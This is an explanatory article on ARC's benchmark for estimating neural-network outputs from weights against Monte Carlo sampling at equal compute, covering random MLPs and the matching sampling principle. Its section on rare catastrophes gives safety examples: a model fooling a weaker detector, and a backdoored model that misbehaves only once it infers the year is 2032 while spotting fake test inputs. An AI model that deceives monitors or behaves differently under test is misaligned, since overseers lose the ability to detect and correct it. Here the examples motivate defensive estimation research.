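# Beating Monte Carlo sampling at equal compute: a benchmark for heuristic estimators of neural network outputs

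## The quantity to be estimated and how sampling estimates it

A heuristic estimator predicts an average property of a neural network's outputs from the network's weights, without running the network on a sample of inputs. The usual method, Monte Carlo sampling, runs the network on random inputs and averages the outputs. Since 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI alignment, has judged heuristic estimators, which it now calls mechanistic estimators, by whether they reach a lower squared error than sampling does with the same amount of computation. Most of the evidence so far concerns one simple family of networks, multilayer perceptrons with random weights.

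Many quantities people want to know about a network are averages over its inputs. One is the expected loss, which training reduces. Another is the probability of a rare output, which is the average of a function that equals 1 when the output occurs and 0 otherwise.

### Random multilayer perceptrons

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a feedforward network in which every neuron receives the outputs of all the neurons in the previous layer. The network alternates between using a weight matrix to compute weighted sums of one layer's values and applying an activation function to each sum separately. The usual activation function in this work is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The width n is the number of neurons in each layer, and the depth L is the number of hidden layers, which are the layers between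 input and output.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, give the input, the output and every hidden layer the same width. They leave out bias terms (constants added to the weighted sums) and apply no activation function after the last matrix. A network with L hidden layers then has L + 1 weight matrices, and with four hidden layers the whole function is

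M(x) = W₅ ReLU(W₄ ReLU(W₃ ReLU(W₂ ReLU(W₁x)))),

where x is a list of n input numbers and each W is an n × n matrix.

"Random" here means untrained, with each weight drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n. This is a standard way to initialize ReLU networks before training, called He initialization. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) derives the variance from the requirement that signals neither grow nor shrink from layer to layer. A weighted sum of n numbers x, with independent weights w of mean zero, has variance n · Var(w) · E[x²]. Each x is the ReLU of a sum from the previous layer. That sum is symmetric about zero and ReLU sets its negative values to zero, so E[x²] is half the sum's variance. Each layer therefore multiplies the variance by ½ · n · Var(w), which equals 1 when Var(w) = 2/n.

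A small mismatch compounds with depth, because scaling the signal by β at each of L layers scales it by β to the power L overall. Kaiming He and colleagues found that a 30-layer network learned when initialized with weight variance 2/n, but stalled under the older "Xavier" rule, which ignores the effect of ReLU and uses variance 1/n. The first layer needs only 1/n, since no ReLU precedes it, but they use 2/n there too because a single extra factor of 2 does not compound. ARC's networks follow this convention, so the weighted sums in their first hidden layer have a variance of about 2.

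### An average over inputs for one particular network

The inputs are standard Gaussian: each of the n input numbers is an independent draw with mean 0 and variance 1. The target is the network's expected output under these inputs,

E[M(X)], with X drawn from N(0, I),

which is a list of n numbers, one for each output neuron. The weights stay fixed throughout. An estimator receives them together with a tolerance ε, and for each output neuron it should return an estimate whose squared error is around ε². Wu and colleagues point out that each of the n numbers is also an expected loss, for a very simple loss function that is linear in the output. Other losses with a closed formula in the output can enter the calculation as one more activation function.

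Using ReLU keeps the problem from being trivial because ReLU lacks the sign symmetry of activation functions such as tanh. With tanh and no bias terms, flipping the sign of the input flips the sign of the output, so every expected output is exactly zero.

Most of the theory of wide networks instead holds the input fixed and averages over the random draw of the weights. For instance, the well-known result that infinitely wide random networks behave as Gaussian processes describes the whole ensemble of possible networks. In terms that Wu and colleagues borrow from statistical physics, an average over the weights is "annealed", while an average for one fixed draw of the weights, such as ARC's target, is "quenched".

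The weights in the last matrix have mean zero, so the target averaged over all possible networks is exactly 0 for every output neuron. A particular network's expected output is generally not 0, and the estimator has to estimate it from that network's weights. With one hidden layer, the square of a neuron's expected output, averaged over networks, is 2/π, or about 0.64. The variance of the output across random inputs averages 2 − 2/π, or about 1.36. The expected output is therefore comparable in size to the noise in a single run of the network.

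Scoring an estimator does involve averaging over weights. Wu and colleagues run the estimator on one network, square the difference between its estimate and the true value, and then average these squared errors over output neurons and independently drawn networks to get the mean squared error (MSE). Averaging over networks is needed because a deterministic estimator makes the same error every time on the same network, and its score on a single network could be misleadingly good or bad by luck.

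### The error of plain sampling

Plain Monte Carlo sampling draws N independent inputs, runs the network on each, and averages the outputs. For a single output neuron, μ is the true expected output and σ² is the variance of the output over random inputs.

The estimate is unbiased. As Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, show in one line, the expectation of an average is the average of the expectations, and each of those is μ. The spread of the estimate follows from the independence of the draws. Variances of independent quantities add, so the sum of N outputs has variance Nσ². Dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N², which leaves σ²/N. Since there is no bias to add, this is also the expected squared error:

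expected squared error = σ²/N, typical error = σ/√N.

Halving the typical error thus takes four times as many samples and four times the work, and each further decimal digit of accuracy multiplies both by a hundred. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) uses the same law to find the number of samples needed for a given error. A squared error of ε² times the output variance takes 1/ε² samples.

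The number of input dimensions does not appear in the formula, so random sampling converges at the same 1/√N rate in 256 dimensions as in one. This is unusual among methods of numerical integration. In one dimension, evenly spaced points do far better than random ones if the function is smooth enough. Weinzierl's *Introduction to Monte Carlo methods* gives an error proportional to 1/m² for the trapezoidal rule with m points, and 1/m⁴ for Simpson's rule. But the computation needed for direct quadrature grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and *Monte Carlo Simulation Techniques* (2020) describes this contrast as the key advantage of Monte Carlo. A grid over 256 inputs with only two points along each axis has 2²⁵⁶ points, or about 10⁷⁷.

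Width still matters indirectly, in two ways. Each sample takes more compute in a wider network, and σ² could in principle change with the architecture. He initialization largely prevents the second effect, because it keeps the variance of the outputs around 1, according to Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*.

"Around 1" is too loose for comparing networks of different depths, so Wu and colleagues divide the MSE by the variance of a single forward pass (one run of the network on one random input). On this scale, called the variance-normalized MSE, sampling with N inputs scores exactly 1/N, so any other estimator's score can be converted into a number of samples. For example, an estimator that scores 0.001 is as accurate as an average over 1,000 runs. Answering 0 for every neuron of a network with one hidden layer scores about 0.64/1.36 = 0.47, so it is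 roughly as accurate as an average over two runs.

Scoring an estimator requires a true value to compare against, and beyond one hidden layer there is generally no exact formula for it. Wu and colleagues therefore approximate the true value by sampling 2³⁴ inputs, about 17 billion, which is far beyond the budget of any estimator under test. They estimate the variance from the same runs. The remaining error in this reference value is about 6 × 10⁻¹¹ on the normalized scale.

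The cost of sampling is the number of samples times the cost of one forward pass. The unit is the FLOP, a single floating-point operation such as an addition or a multiplication. Multiplying a list of n numbers by an n × n matrix produces n sums, and each sum takes n multiplications and about n additions, so the product costs about 2n² FLOPs. A network of width 256 with 4 hidden layers has 5 weight matrices, and one forward pass costs

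2 × 256² × 5 = 655,360 ≈ 6.6 × 10⁵ FLOPs.

The ReLUs add about a thousand comparisons, which hardly changes the total.

Drawing 10,000 samples from this network takes about 6.6 × 10⁹ FLOPs and gives a variance-normalized MSE of 1/10,000, a typical error of 1% of the output's standard deviation. Reducing the error to 0.5% takes 40,000 samples and 2.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs, and reducing it to 0.1% takes a million samples and 6.6 × 10¹¹ FLOPs.

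### Estimating the same number without samples

The idea of a heuristic estimator comes from an earlier ARC paper, *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022), which starts from the way mathematicians guess at quantities they cannot calculate. If nothing is known about how X and Y are related, E[X] · E[Y] can serve as a default estimate of the average of XY, open to revision. For example, integers up to N are prime with probability about 1/ln N, so treating "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent suggests about N/(ln N)² twin prime pairs below N. But if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd and therefore more likely to be prime. All the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%.

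Christiano and colleagues define a heuristic estimator as an efficient program that takes a formally specified quantity and a set of arguments about it, and always returns a best guess, whereas a proof checker gives no answer until it receives a valid proof. They also distinguish heuristic reasoning from simulation. For example, counting many twin primes is evidence that there are infinitely many, but the argument from independence gives a reason why there should be, which holds unless some overlooked structure changes the answer.

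Mean propagation is the simplest version of this for a neural network, and a single ReLU layer is enough to show how it works. Take one neuron in the first hidden layer. Its weighted sum z adds up independent Gaussian inputs, so z is itself Gaussian, with mean 0 and a variance s² equal to the sum of the squares of the neuron's incoming weights. No sampling is needed to find s², since the weights are given. The average of max(z, 0) for such a z is a standard integral:

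E[ReLU(z)] = s/√(2π) ≈ 0.40 s.

Under He initialization, s² is close to 2, so each neuron's average output is about 0.56, varying slightly with its weights. Multiplying these averages by the next weight matrix gives the average of every weighted sum in the next layer. If the network has only one hidden layer, those sums are the outputs and their averages are exact.

Mean propagation becomes approximate at the second hidden layer. The sums entering that layer combine ReLU outputs, which are not Gaussian and are slightly correlated because they all depend on the same inputs. At width 256, the correlation between two neurons' sums in the first layer is typically about 1/16. Each correlation is weak, but there are more than 32,000 pairs, and mean propagation ignores them all. In the version Wu and colleagues use, the method computes the variance of each ReLU output (about 0.68 in the first layer),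 averages these variances over the layer, and carries that average forward with the list of means. It then treats the next layer's sums as Gaussian and applies the same kind of integral again, layer by layer, until it reaches the output.

In 2022, Christiano and colleagues defined a cruder version, mean propagation, which tracked only means through arithmetic circuits, which are chains of additions and multiplications. For a circuit that squares a standard Gaussian number z, the rule treats the two factors of z as independent, so it multiplies their means and returns 0, although the true mean of z² is 1. To fix this, they also tracked the covariance of every pair of quantities, and then higher-order terms. ARC later developed this approach, called cumulant propagation, for MLPs.

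Even the version that also tracks variance does only about twice the arithmetic of a forward pass, because at each layer it multiplies the means by the weight matrix and then adds up the squared weights. For the network of width 256 with four hidden layers, the whole estimate takes roughly as much compute as two samples.

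## Why plain sampling is the standard to beat

Mean propagation takes about as much compute as two samples, but this means little without a standard of accuracy. The case for using plain sampling as that standard rests partly on uncontroversial points about how sampling behaves, and partly on a more contestable claim about what an estimator with access to the weights should achieve.

### What sampling achieves without understanding

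Sampling requires only a way to draw inputs and run the function. It works without any knowledge of the function's internals, whether the function is a random MLP, a trained language model or a program that calls other programs. With N independent samples, the mean squared error is σ²/N as long as the variance σ² is finite. If the output is always 0 or 1, the variance is at most 1/4, so 10,000 samples give a root-mean-square error of at most 0.005 whatever the function computes.

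Anyone who can run N forward passes therefore has a fallback with a known error, and little reason to use a method that does worse. Few other methods could serve as this kind of reference. Mean propagation, for example, is exact for some functions and badly wrong for others, and its output does not show which.

Machine learning already uses sampling. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, estimates the expected loss and its gradient from a small batch of examples at every step. Wu and colleagues remark that people rarely question this practice. They compare it to estimating a definite integral from random points, which is wasteful if the integral has a formula.

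Some sampling methods are stronger than plain sampling. Importance sampling, for example, draws inputs from a distribution in which the event of interest is more common, then reweights the results to correct for the change. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work, Hilton (2025) described tests on small transformers with one to four layers. The best importance-sampling methods beat ARC's best method that used the model's internals, which in turn beat plain sampling. Hilton added that the strongest versions of ARC's conjecture would require beating every sampling method, so plain sampling is the minimum standard.

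### What access to the weights should add

Anyone who has the weights can both run the network and inspect the weights. Hilton calls random sampling a kind of blind search and argues that a search guided by the network's structure should do at least as well. ARC concludes that an estimator has missed some of that structure if it has access to the weights and still loses to sampling.

The conclusion does not follow from access to the weights alone, because the comparison is at equal compute and extracting the information in the weights may take too much compute. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Mike Winer of ARC discusses an extreme case from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be rewritten so that no efficient procedure can learn anything from its code beyond its input-output behavior. If someone scrambled a network's weights in this way, having them would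 be no more useful in practice than being able to run the network. Hilton gives the related example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger for unusual behavior, which may be impossible to find efficiently by inspecting the finished network.

ARC proposes giving the estimator an explanation π, a string about as long as the network's parameters, that points out the structure. For trained networks, ARC hopes to build this explanation during training, as the structure forms. The core of ARC's matching sampling principle is that an estimator with a complete explanation should never do worse than sampling.

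Wu and colleagues call this conjecture bold. If it holds for all estimation problems, we should be able to estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play any games, by reasoning from the rules and from the strengths and weaknesses of the networks' strategies.

### Two circuits with an average of 0.49

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the argument with a Boolean circuit (a network of logic gates) that has 100 input bits and one output bit. Mean propagation predicts an average output of 0.5, but the true average is about 0.49. With 10,000 random inputs, sampling has a typical error of 0.005, which is half that gap, so it can detect the difference. An estimator that always answers 0.5 has a squared error of 0.0001, and sampling does better than that after about 2,500 runs.

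If the outputs on all 2¹⁰⁰ inputs behaved like independent coin flips, their average would typically differ from 0.5 by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶. A gap of 0.01 is far too large to be chance, so something about the circuit must cause it.

One possible cause is that several gates use the same inputs. For example, in the circuit (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃), mean propagation gives each bracket an average of 1/4 and multiplies them to get 1/16. But x₂ appears in both brackets, so the circuit outputs 1 exactly when all three inputs are 1, which has probability 1/8. If the explanation includes which inputs are shared, the estimator can correct for the correlations without running the circuit.

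In ARC's other example, only the first 10 input bits affect the output, which leaves 1,024 distinct cases, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of them. That percentage needs no further explanation, because 49% is about 502 cases, and 1,024 coin flips typically give 512 heads, plus or minus 16. The explanation can include the fact that the other 90 bits are irrelevant, but the estimator has to run the circuit on all 1,024 cases to compute the percentage, which is then exact. Sampling 1,024 random inputs still has a typical error of about 1.6 percentage points, because it repeats some cases and misses about 37% of them.

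If the budget allows fewer than 1,024 runs, ARC recommends checking as many cases as possible and counting each of the others as 1/2. The benefit is easy to calculate if we treat the 1,024 outputs as fair coin flips. After m runs, 1,024 − m cases remain unchecked, and each adds a variance of 1/4 to the total. On the variance-normalized scale, the estimator's MSE is therefore (1,024 − m)/1,024², compared with 1/m for sampling.

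| Runs of the circuit (m) | MSE of sampling | MSE of checking distinct cases | Sampling's error is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0625 | 0.00096 | 65 |
| 128 | 0.0078 | 0.00085 | 9 |
| 512 | 0.0020 | 0.00049 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.00002 | 44 |
| 1,024 | 0.00098 | 0 | (exact answer) |

The advantage is smallest at 512 runs, where avoiding repeats halves the error and counting each unchecked case as 1/2 halves it again. No method can improve on this, since by assumption nothing predicts the unchecked outputs. ARC describes both errors at this budget as on the order of 1/512.

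For a circuit with R effectively random cases, the same calculation shows that the advantage is smallest at R/2 runs, where it is a factor of 4. So for any budget, there is some circuit on which even a complete explanation beats sampling by only a small constant factor. This is why ARC's general principle is limited to matching sampling.

ARC still expects that a method that matches sampling on every network would beat it by a wide margin on trained networks, because training creates a lot of structure. The circuits make this plausible, but their structure takes only one sentence to describe, and the structure in a trained network may be much harder to describe and use.

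### An older argument against randomness

Eliezer Yudkowsky made a more general form of this argument in *Worse Than Random*, a 2008 essay that ARC cites. The essay's main example is a combination lock with 20 numbers and four steps, which has 160,000 combinations. Someone who enters 0-0-0-0 over and over will almost certainly never open it, and would do better entering combinations at random. Random entry is better only because the combination stays the same between attempts, so there is no point in repeating a failed attempt. Someone who knows this can do better still by trying the combinations in order, which takes about 80,000 attempts on average instead of 160,000.

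Yudkowsky concludes that if someone knows enough to see that a particular deterministic method is worse than a random one, they can use that knowledge to design a deterministic method that beats both. This was not the usual view in machine learning, and he acknowledges in his follow-up essay, *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, that researchers see nothing strange about a randomized algorithm outperforming its deterministic counterpart.

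*Worse Than Random* allows for two exceptions. The first is that randomness can help against an intelligent adversary. If a tester always uses the same inputs, someone who knows them can build a network that behaves well only on those inputs. The second is that using all the available knowledge can take more computation than it is worth.

The exception for compute matters more here because ARC's test takes compute into account. If analyzing a network's weights always took a thousand times as much compute as sampling to the same accuracy, Yudkowsky's principle would still hold, but ARC's would be false. ARC's principle is therefore much stronger than Yudkowsky's, which it cites, and the older argument supports only part of it.

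### Catastrophes too rare to sample

ARC's interest in beating sampling comes from AI safety, where the worst failures may be too rare to show up in any practical number of samples. *Competing with sampling* describes a simple scheme for training a model M to avoid catastrophes. It uses a detector C, which classifies each output as catastrophic (1) or not (0). The detector could be a group of language models that carefully investigates what M is doing.

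One training process then searches for a distribution D of inputs that maximizes the average of C(M(x)), the probability of a catastrophe, while another adjusts M to minimize that probability. Running the detector on every output after deployment would make this training unnecessary, but the detector may be much slower than the model.

ARC sees two main problems with the scheme. One is that a model more capable than the detector might fool it, which ARC hopes to address with separate research on detecting outputs that look safe for unusual reasons. The other is that the probability of a catastrophe is hard to estimate. If that probability is one in a billion, a billion runs of both the model and the detector will produce about one example, and new estimates have to be made as the model changes during training.

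The Alignment Research Center uses a simplified example to show how understanding could help. Suppose the detector returns 1 only when three independent conditions all hold, each with probability one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁸, so plain sampling would need roughly 10¹⁸ runs to find one case. Someone who knows about the three conditions can instead estimate each probability separately with about a million samples and multiply the results, using about 3 × 10⁶ samples in total.

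With these sample counts, each event turns up only about once, so the estimates are rough. Reducing the error to 10% for each event takes about a hundred times as many samples, but plain sampling requires a similar increase, so the advantage is still a factor of hundreds of billions.

However, the estimate relies heavily on the three conditions being independent. If the same trigger causes all three, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher than the estimate. An explanation that leaves out such a trigger would make a dangerous model look safe.

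Hilton gives a more realistic example, in which a model behaves normally until it concludes from its inputs that the year is 2032. Testers could try to trigger the bad behavior with fake newspaper articles, but a capable model might notice inconsistencies in them. With a good estimator of low probabilities, testers could instead randomize the details they are unsure of, such as the president's name, so that a tiny fraction of the articles would be convincing. They could then estimate how often the model would misbehave.

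For example, an estimator might find three neurons that each respond to a different detail and cause the bad behavior only when all three are active. It could then assign a probability to that combination even if nobody had found an input that produces it. Hilton cares about such small probabilities because they can rise sharply when the model encounters inputs that differ from those in testing.

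### What the target changed at ARC

Before 2025, ARC had no way to decide whether an estimate was good enough. ARC acknowledges in *Competing with sampling* that its earlier work had "no particular benchmark". The twin prime example from 2022, for instance, shows how new arguments can improve an estimate, but not when the estimate is good enough. With sampling as the benchmark, researchers can settle by proof or experiment whether a method is good enough for a given problem.

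The answer can be no. In ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, the test covers several problems besides neural networks. ARC's methods roughly match or beat sampling, up to logarithmic factors, at estimating the volume of an intersection of random half-spaces and the number of solutions to a random logical formula. They fall further behind at estimating the permanent of a random matrix of zeros and ones. (The permanent is a sum like the determinant, but without the minus signs.)

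The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also credits its new target of outperforming sampling with improving cumulant propagation, a method it proposed in 2022. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* attributes the discovery of several essential details to this focus.

One of these details concerns the series the method uses to approximate an activation function's effect on covariances. For two different neurons, each successive term contains a higher power of their covariance, which is small in a wide network, so the method can drop the later terms. But a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which does not shrink with width, so dropping the later terms leaves an error that does not shrink either. The improved method separately handles cases where the same neuron appears more than once.

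When Wu and colleagues removed this correction and a related one, the MSE stopped falling as the networks got wider, and the method fell behind sampling at large widths. This supports ARC's account. The uncorrected method still gives plausible-looking estimates, and its flaw becomes obvious only in a test that requires the error to keep falling.

### Surprise accounting and worst-case proofs

ARC previously used a different measure, which it calls surprise accounting. An observation with probability p has log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads has 1 bit. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* adds the surprise in the explanation itself, meaning how many things had to work out for no apparent reason, to the surprise that remains in the network's behavior given the explanation.

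ARC's example is a Boolean circuit with 8 inputs that outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs. Without an explanation, each result is as surprising as a coin flip, which is 1 bit, for a total of 256 bits. Specifying that the last gate is an OR takes 1 bit. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so each result then carries log₂(4/3), or about 0.42 bits, and the total falls to about 107 bits, including the 1 bit for the explanation. A full explanation is that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other half, and the last gate combines the two halves with OR. Specifying this pattern takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise in the output.

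Surprise accounting has the advantage of defining full understanding. An explanation is complete when its total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimization used to select the network. According to ARC's *AlgZoo*, a post about small trained networks, this is usually a harder goal than matching sampling. It is also harder to apply, because it requires counting both the coincidences in an explanation and the bits of optimization in a training run. Hilton was confused about why an explanation had to satisfy this kind of formal requirement at all. The goal of matching sampling ties an explanation directly to its use in producing accurate estimates.

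Another way to judge an explanation is by the mathematical guarantees it makes possible. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on 151 small transformers trained to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They proved lower bounds on each model's accuracy and measured how much computation each proof took and how close its bound came to the true accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes these as measures of an explanation's simplicity and accuracy, respectively, and notes a trade-off between them.

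In these results, proofs that take less compute give weaker guarantees. Checking all 16.8 million possible inputs takes about 2⁴⁷ FLOPs and gives the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average. A proof that analyzes the model's main components separately takes about 2²⁵ FLOPs and guarantees at least 95.3% accuracy. A shorter proof, which relies more on an understanding of how the model works, takes about 2²¹ FLOPs and guarantees at least 70.2%.

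The bounds weaken because a proof has to use the worst case for everything it does not explain. Gross and colleagues found that these worst-case errors compound from one component to the next, even when the actual errors are small. By contrast, sampling one of these models on 10,000 random inputs would typically estimate its accuracy to within about 0.03 percentage points, but it would prove only that the model is right on the inputs tested, at most 0.06% of the total.

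ARC supported the work on compact proofs but considers provable guarantees unworkable for large networks. A proof must rule out every harmful interaction between a network's parts, whereas someone making a heuristic estimate can assume there are none until one is pointed out. While visiting ARC, Gabriel Wu wrote a heuristic explanation of the transformer model used in the compact proofs work, approximating the error terms instead of bounding them. ARC reports that the resulting estimates are much closer to the model's true accuracy than the proved bounds are.

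Researchers also had to write the early proofs by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how, in principle, to derive a proof automatically from a crosscoder, which breaks down a network's activations into a set of features shared across layers. The errors are still too large to give a meaningful bound for a whole language model, even one with 33 million parameters.

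Comparing MSE at matched compute avoids most of these difficulties. It requires only a count of operations and an accurate value to check the estimates against, and it puts every method on the same scale. But squared error is a poor measure for very rare events. If an event has a small probability p, always answering 0 has a squared error of p², while averaging N samples has a mean squared error of about p/N. Always answering 0 therefore beats sampling when N is less than 1/p, even though it can never warn that the event might happen.

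For this reason, Hilton's transformer experiments used a different loss function, better suited to very small probabilities. They also covered only events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, because the true values came from running each model a billion times. Sampling could not supply a true value for an event with probability 10⁻¹⁸.

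## The matching sampling principle stated exactly

ARC's matching sampling principle (MSP) has several versions, which differ mainly in how much help the estimator gets besides the weights. All of them contain the word "mechanistic", which has no formal definition.

### The first version

An architecture M is a function with adjustable parameters θ, and M_θ is the function given by one setting of θ. In the Alignment Research Center's notation, M_θ takes a string of n bits and returns a number, so n counts input bits here, not neurons. The target is the average of M_θ(x) over all 2ⁿ strings x. This setup can also cover other kinds of input. To study how a classifier behaves on pictures of animals, for example, the first part of M_θ can be a generative model that turns random bits into a picture, and the second part can be the classifier.

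An estimator G receives θ, an explanation π and a tolerance ε. In its first version, the principle is that for every architecture M there is an estimator G such that, for every θ, there is an explanation π with |π| ≤ O(|θ|) such that, for every ε > 0:

- G(θ, π, ε) runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²).
- (G(θ, π, ε) − E[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² · Var[M_θ(x)].
- G is mechanistic.

Time(M_θ) is the time one run takes, so the budget allows about 1/ε² runs. The O(·) hides a constant factor, which may depend on the architecture but not on θ or ε. At ε = 0.01, sampling uses 10,000 runs, and an estimator that always takes five times as much compute as sampling would still satisfy the principle. Comparisons in counted FLOPs are stricter because the factor of five then counts against the estimator.

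The error bound is the expected squared error of an average over 1/ε² independent runs. Sampling meets it on average over its random draws, while this version requires G to meet it for every θ. Once 1/ε² exceeds 2ⁿ, G can run every input and return the exact average, so the principle is nontrivial only for smaller budgets. With 100 input bits, every feasible budget is smaller than 2ⁿ.

The order of the clauses matters. G comes before θ, so the same program must work for every setting of the parameters. π comes after θ but before ε, so the same explanation must work for both rough and precise estimates.

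π adds no information that θ lacks, but it spares G the work of finding the structure. It is written for a program to read, and the Alignment Research Center expects that it may be as incomprehensible to people as the network itself. ARC limits its length for a practical reason: it wants to learn π alongside θ, so a training step on π should take no longer than a training step on θ. It also thinks this length is enough, because an object with much more non-redundant structure than its own size would be an "outrageous coincidence". That is an intuition, and nobody has proved it.

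### An explanation that contains the answer

The first version allows π to be the answer itself. If M_θ always returns 0 or 1, its average is k/2ⁿ for some whole number k between 0 and 2ⁿ, and n + 1 bits are enough to write k down. A network with 100 input bits normally has far more than 101 bits of parameters, so the answer fits within the length limit. G can then copy the answer from π with no error and almost no computation.

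We could object that such an estimator is not mechanistic, but that would put even more weight on the one undefined word. The Alignment Research Center instead changes the question. Someone who understands the structure of M_θ should be able to answer many questions about it, as long as nobody has picked the questions to be unfair. The network therefore takes two inputs, a context c and the usual random input x. The explanation comes first, then a random draw of c, and G has to estimate the average over x for that particular c. The error bound becomes

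E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].

The other clauses are unchanged. This is ARC's main version of the principle, and the one it endorses. With 100 bits of context there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) questions, so a table of all their answers would take far more space than any network's parameters.

The bound holds on average over contexts because a guarantee for every context would be too strong. For example, M_θ might treat c as a computer program and run it on x. Some programs are extremely hard to analyze, and π, which is fixed before c is given, cannot help with any particular one.

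The repair doesn't help with an architecture that ignores its context c, because there is then only one answer and π can contain it. The principle is still far from trivial, because it has to hold for every architecture, including those whose answer varies greatly with c.

How a problem divides into θ, c and x determines how much help the estimator gets. The Alignment Research Center discusses these cases:

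| Problem | Parameters θ | Context c | Random input x | Explanation π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random MLP | none | all the weights | Gaussian input | none |
| Intersection of random half-spaces | none | the directions of the half-spaces | a random direction | none |
| Two-layer MLP with a trained second layer | second-layer weights | first-layer weights | Gaussian input | up to order of θ |
| Random program | none | the program | the program's input | none |
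| Any program | the program | part of its input | the rest of its input | up to order of θ |

For random MLPs, the weights are the context and θ is empty, so the explanation is empty too. ARC's reason, given in its post on random products, is that a randomly initialized network has no structure that anyone needs to point out. Results on random MLPs therefore test the estimator G without testing any explanation.

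The two-layer network is the simplest neural network in the table that needs one. ARC does not expect cumulant propagation to work there, because the method keeps only low-order cumulants, and for some second-layer weights the largest cumulants may be of higher order. ARC's partial solution, as of 2025, approximates the sum entering the output neuron by a polynomial in the inputs and stores arrays of the polynomial's coefficients in π. The arrays fit within the length limit as long as 1/ε² is smaller than the number of hidden neurons. G still has to sum an infinite series built from the coefficients, and ARC had no efficient way to do this in general.

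The two rows about programs are the most ambitious, because any architecture and its parameters can be rewritten as a program of length |θ| plus a constant. An estimator that handled every program, given an explanation, would therefore establish the principle for every architecture. ARC cuts every program off after a million steps to limit running time.

When the programs are random, G receives no explanation. Most random programs do nothing interesting, but each has some chance of being drawn, so the error must go to zero on all of them as ε shrinks, including the few with intricate structure. ARC thinks an estimator that did this well would have to search for structure systematically, and calls the claim "arguably bold".

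### Finding the explanation while the network trains

An explanation is of little practical use if no one can find it, so the "train and explain" version of the principle also requires a way to find it. In this version, training is an algorithm T that turns a string of random bits s into parameters θ. For an ordinary network, T is stochastic gradient descent, and s determines the initial weights and the choice of training examples at each step. The conjecture is that every T has a matching explaining algorithm that receives the same s, outputs π, and takes at most a constant factor longer than T. The error bound is the same as before, except that it averages over s as well as c.

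Because the explaining algorithm has s, it can follow the training run and record each piece of structure as it forms. The Alignment Research Center calls the extra time spent finding π an "alignment tax", which is 100% if finding π takes as long as finding θ. The main version of the principle is the special case in which both algorithms have unlimited time, so training can produce the worst possible θ and the explaining algorithm can then find the most helpful possible π for that θ.

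The Alignment Research Center (ARC) compares the whole plan to a proof by induction. A network at initialization is the base case, and the inductive step would be a procedure that updates π after each gradient step. ARC expects the inductive step to be much harder. Mike Winer of ARC writes that the researchers have not yet found a non-trivial problem of this type that they fully understand, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". In *Returning to ARC*, the organization's returning executive director has since named techniques for finding mechanistic explanations, and using them to detect and address misalignment, as the main focus for the next six months.

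The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a rough idea of what π might contain. It defines an efficient compression of θ as a significantly shorter program that can rebuild θ in time proportional to its length. For example, if the second layer of a network were a copy of the first, the compression could store one layer and an instruction to repeat it. ARC would first look for an estimator that needs no explanation when θ has no efficient compression, on the theory that such parameters behave like random ones. For any other θ, π would be the compression, and the estimator would analyze π instead of θ.

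The Alignment Research Center later wrote that this does not work quite as stated. A network might first apply a one-way function to its own weights, meaning a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to invert. The structure that matters could then lie in the function's output, and a compression of the weights would miss it.

Running time is another difficulty. AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, without a training set, so the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are enough to reproduce its weights. That description is very short, but using it means repeating the entire training run. Winer of ARC suggests that π might have to be a series of programs, each longer but faster to run than the one before.

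The principle does not require G to check that π is true. Suppose training tries random settings of θ until, by chance, it finds one with an unusually high average output. The explaining algorithm has access to the search, so it can record in π that θ has this property, but it has no short proof, and G has to use the claim without verifying it. The Alignment Research Center considers this acceptable because it wants a guarantee of accuracy on average over training runs, which the error bound already provides.

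If G did have to check the explanation, ARC would multiply G's time budget by |θ|. To see where this factor comes from, suppose every θ gives an unrelated random function with R equally likely cases, each 0 or 1, and someone picks the θ whose average is furthest from 1/2. A typical function's average differs from 1/2 by about 1/(2√R), and the largest difference among 2^|θ| candidates is about 1.2√|θ| times that. Answering 1/2 then gives a squared error of about 0.35|θ|/R, compared with ε²/4 for sampling. If R is above about 1.4|θ|/ε², answering 1/2 is accurate enough. If R is below that, G can run every case with a budget of about 1.4|θ|/ε² runs. An extra factor of about |θ| is therefore enough in both cases, but for a network with a million bits of parameters it makes the estimate take a million times as long. ARC does not expect that to be feasible in practice.

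### The version without a tolerance

The principle looks much weaker when ε = 1. G is then allowed about as much time as one run of the network, and its squared error, averaged over contexts, can be as large as the variance of one run. For a random MLP with one hidden layer, answering 0 for every neuron is good enough, because its variance-normalized MSE is about 0.47.

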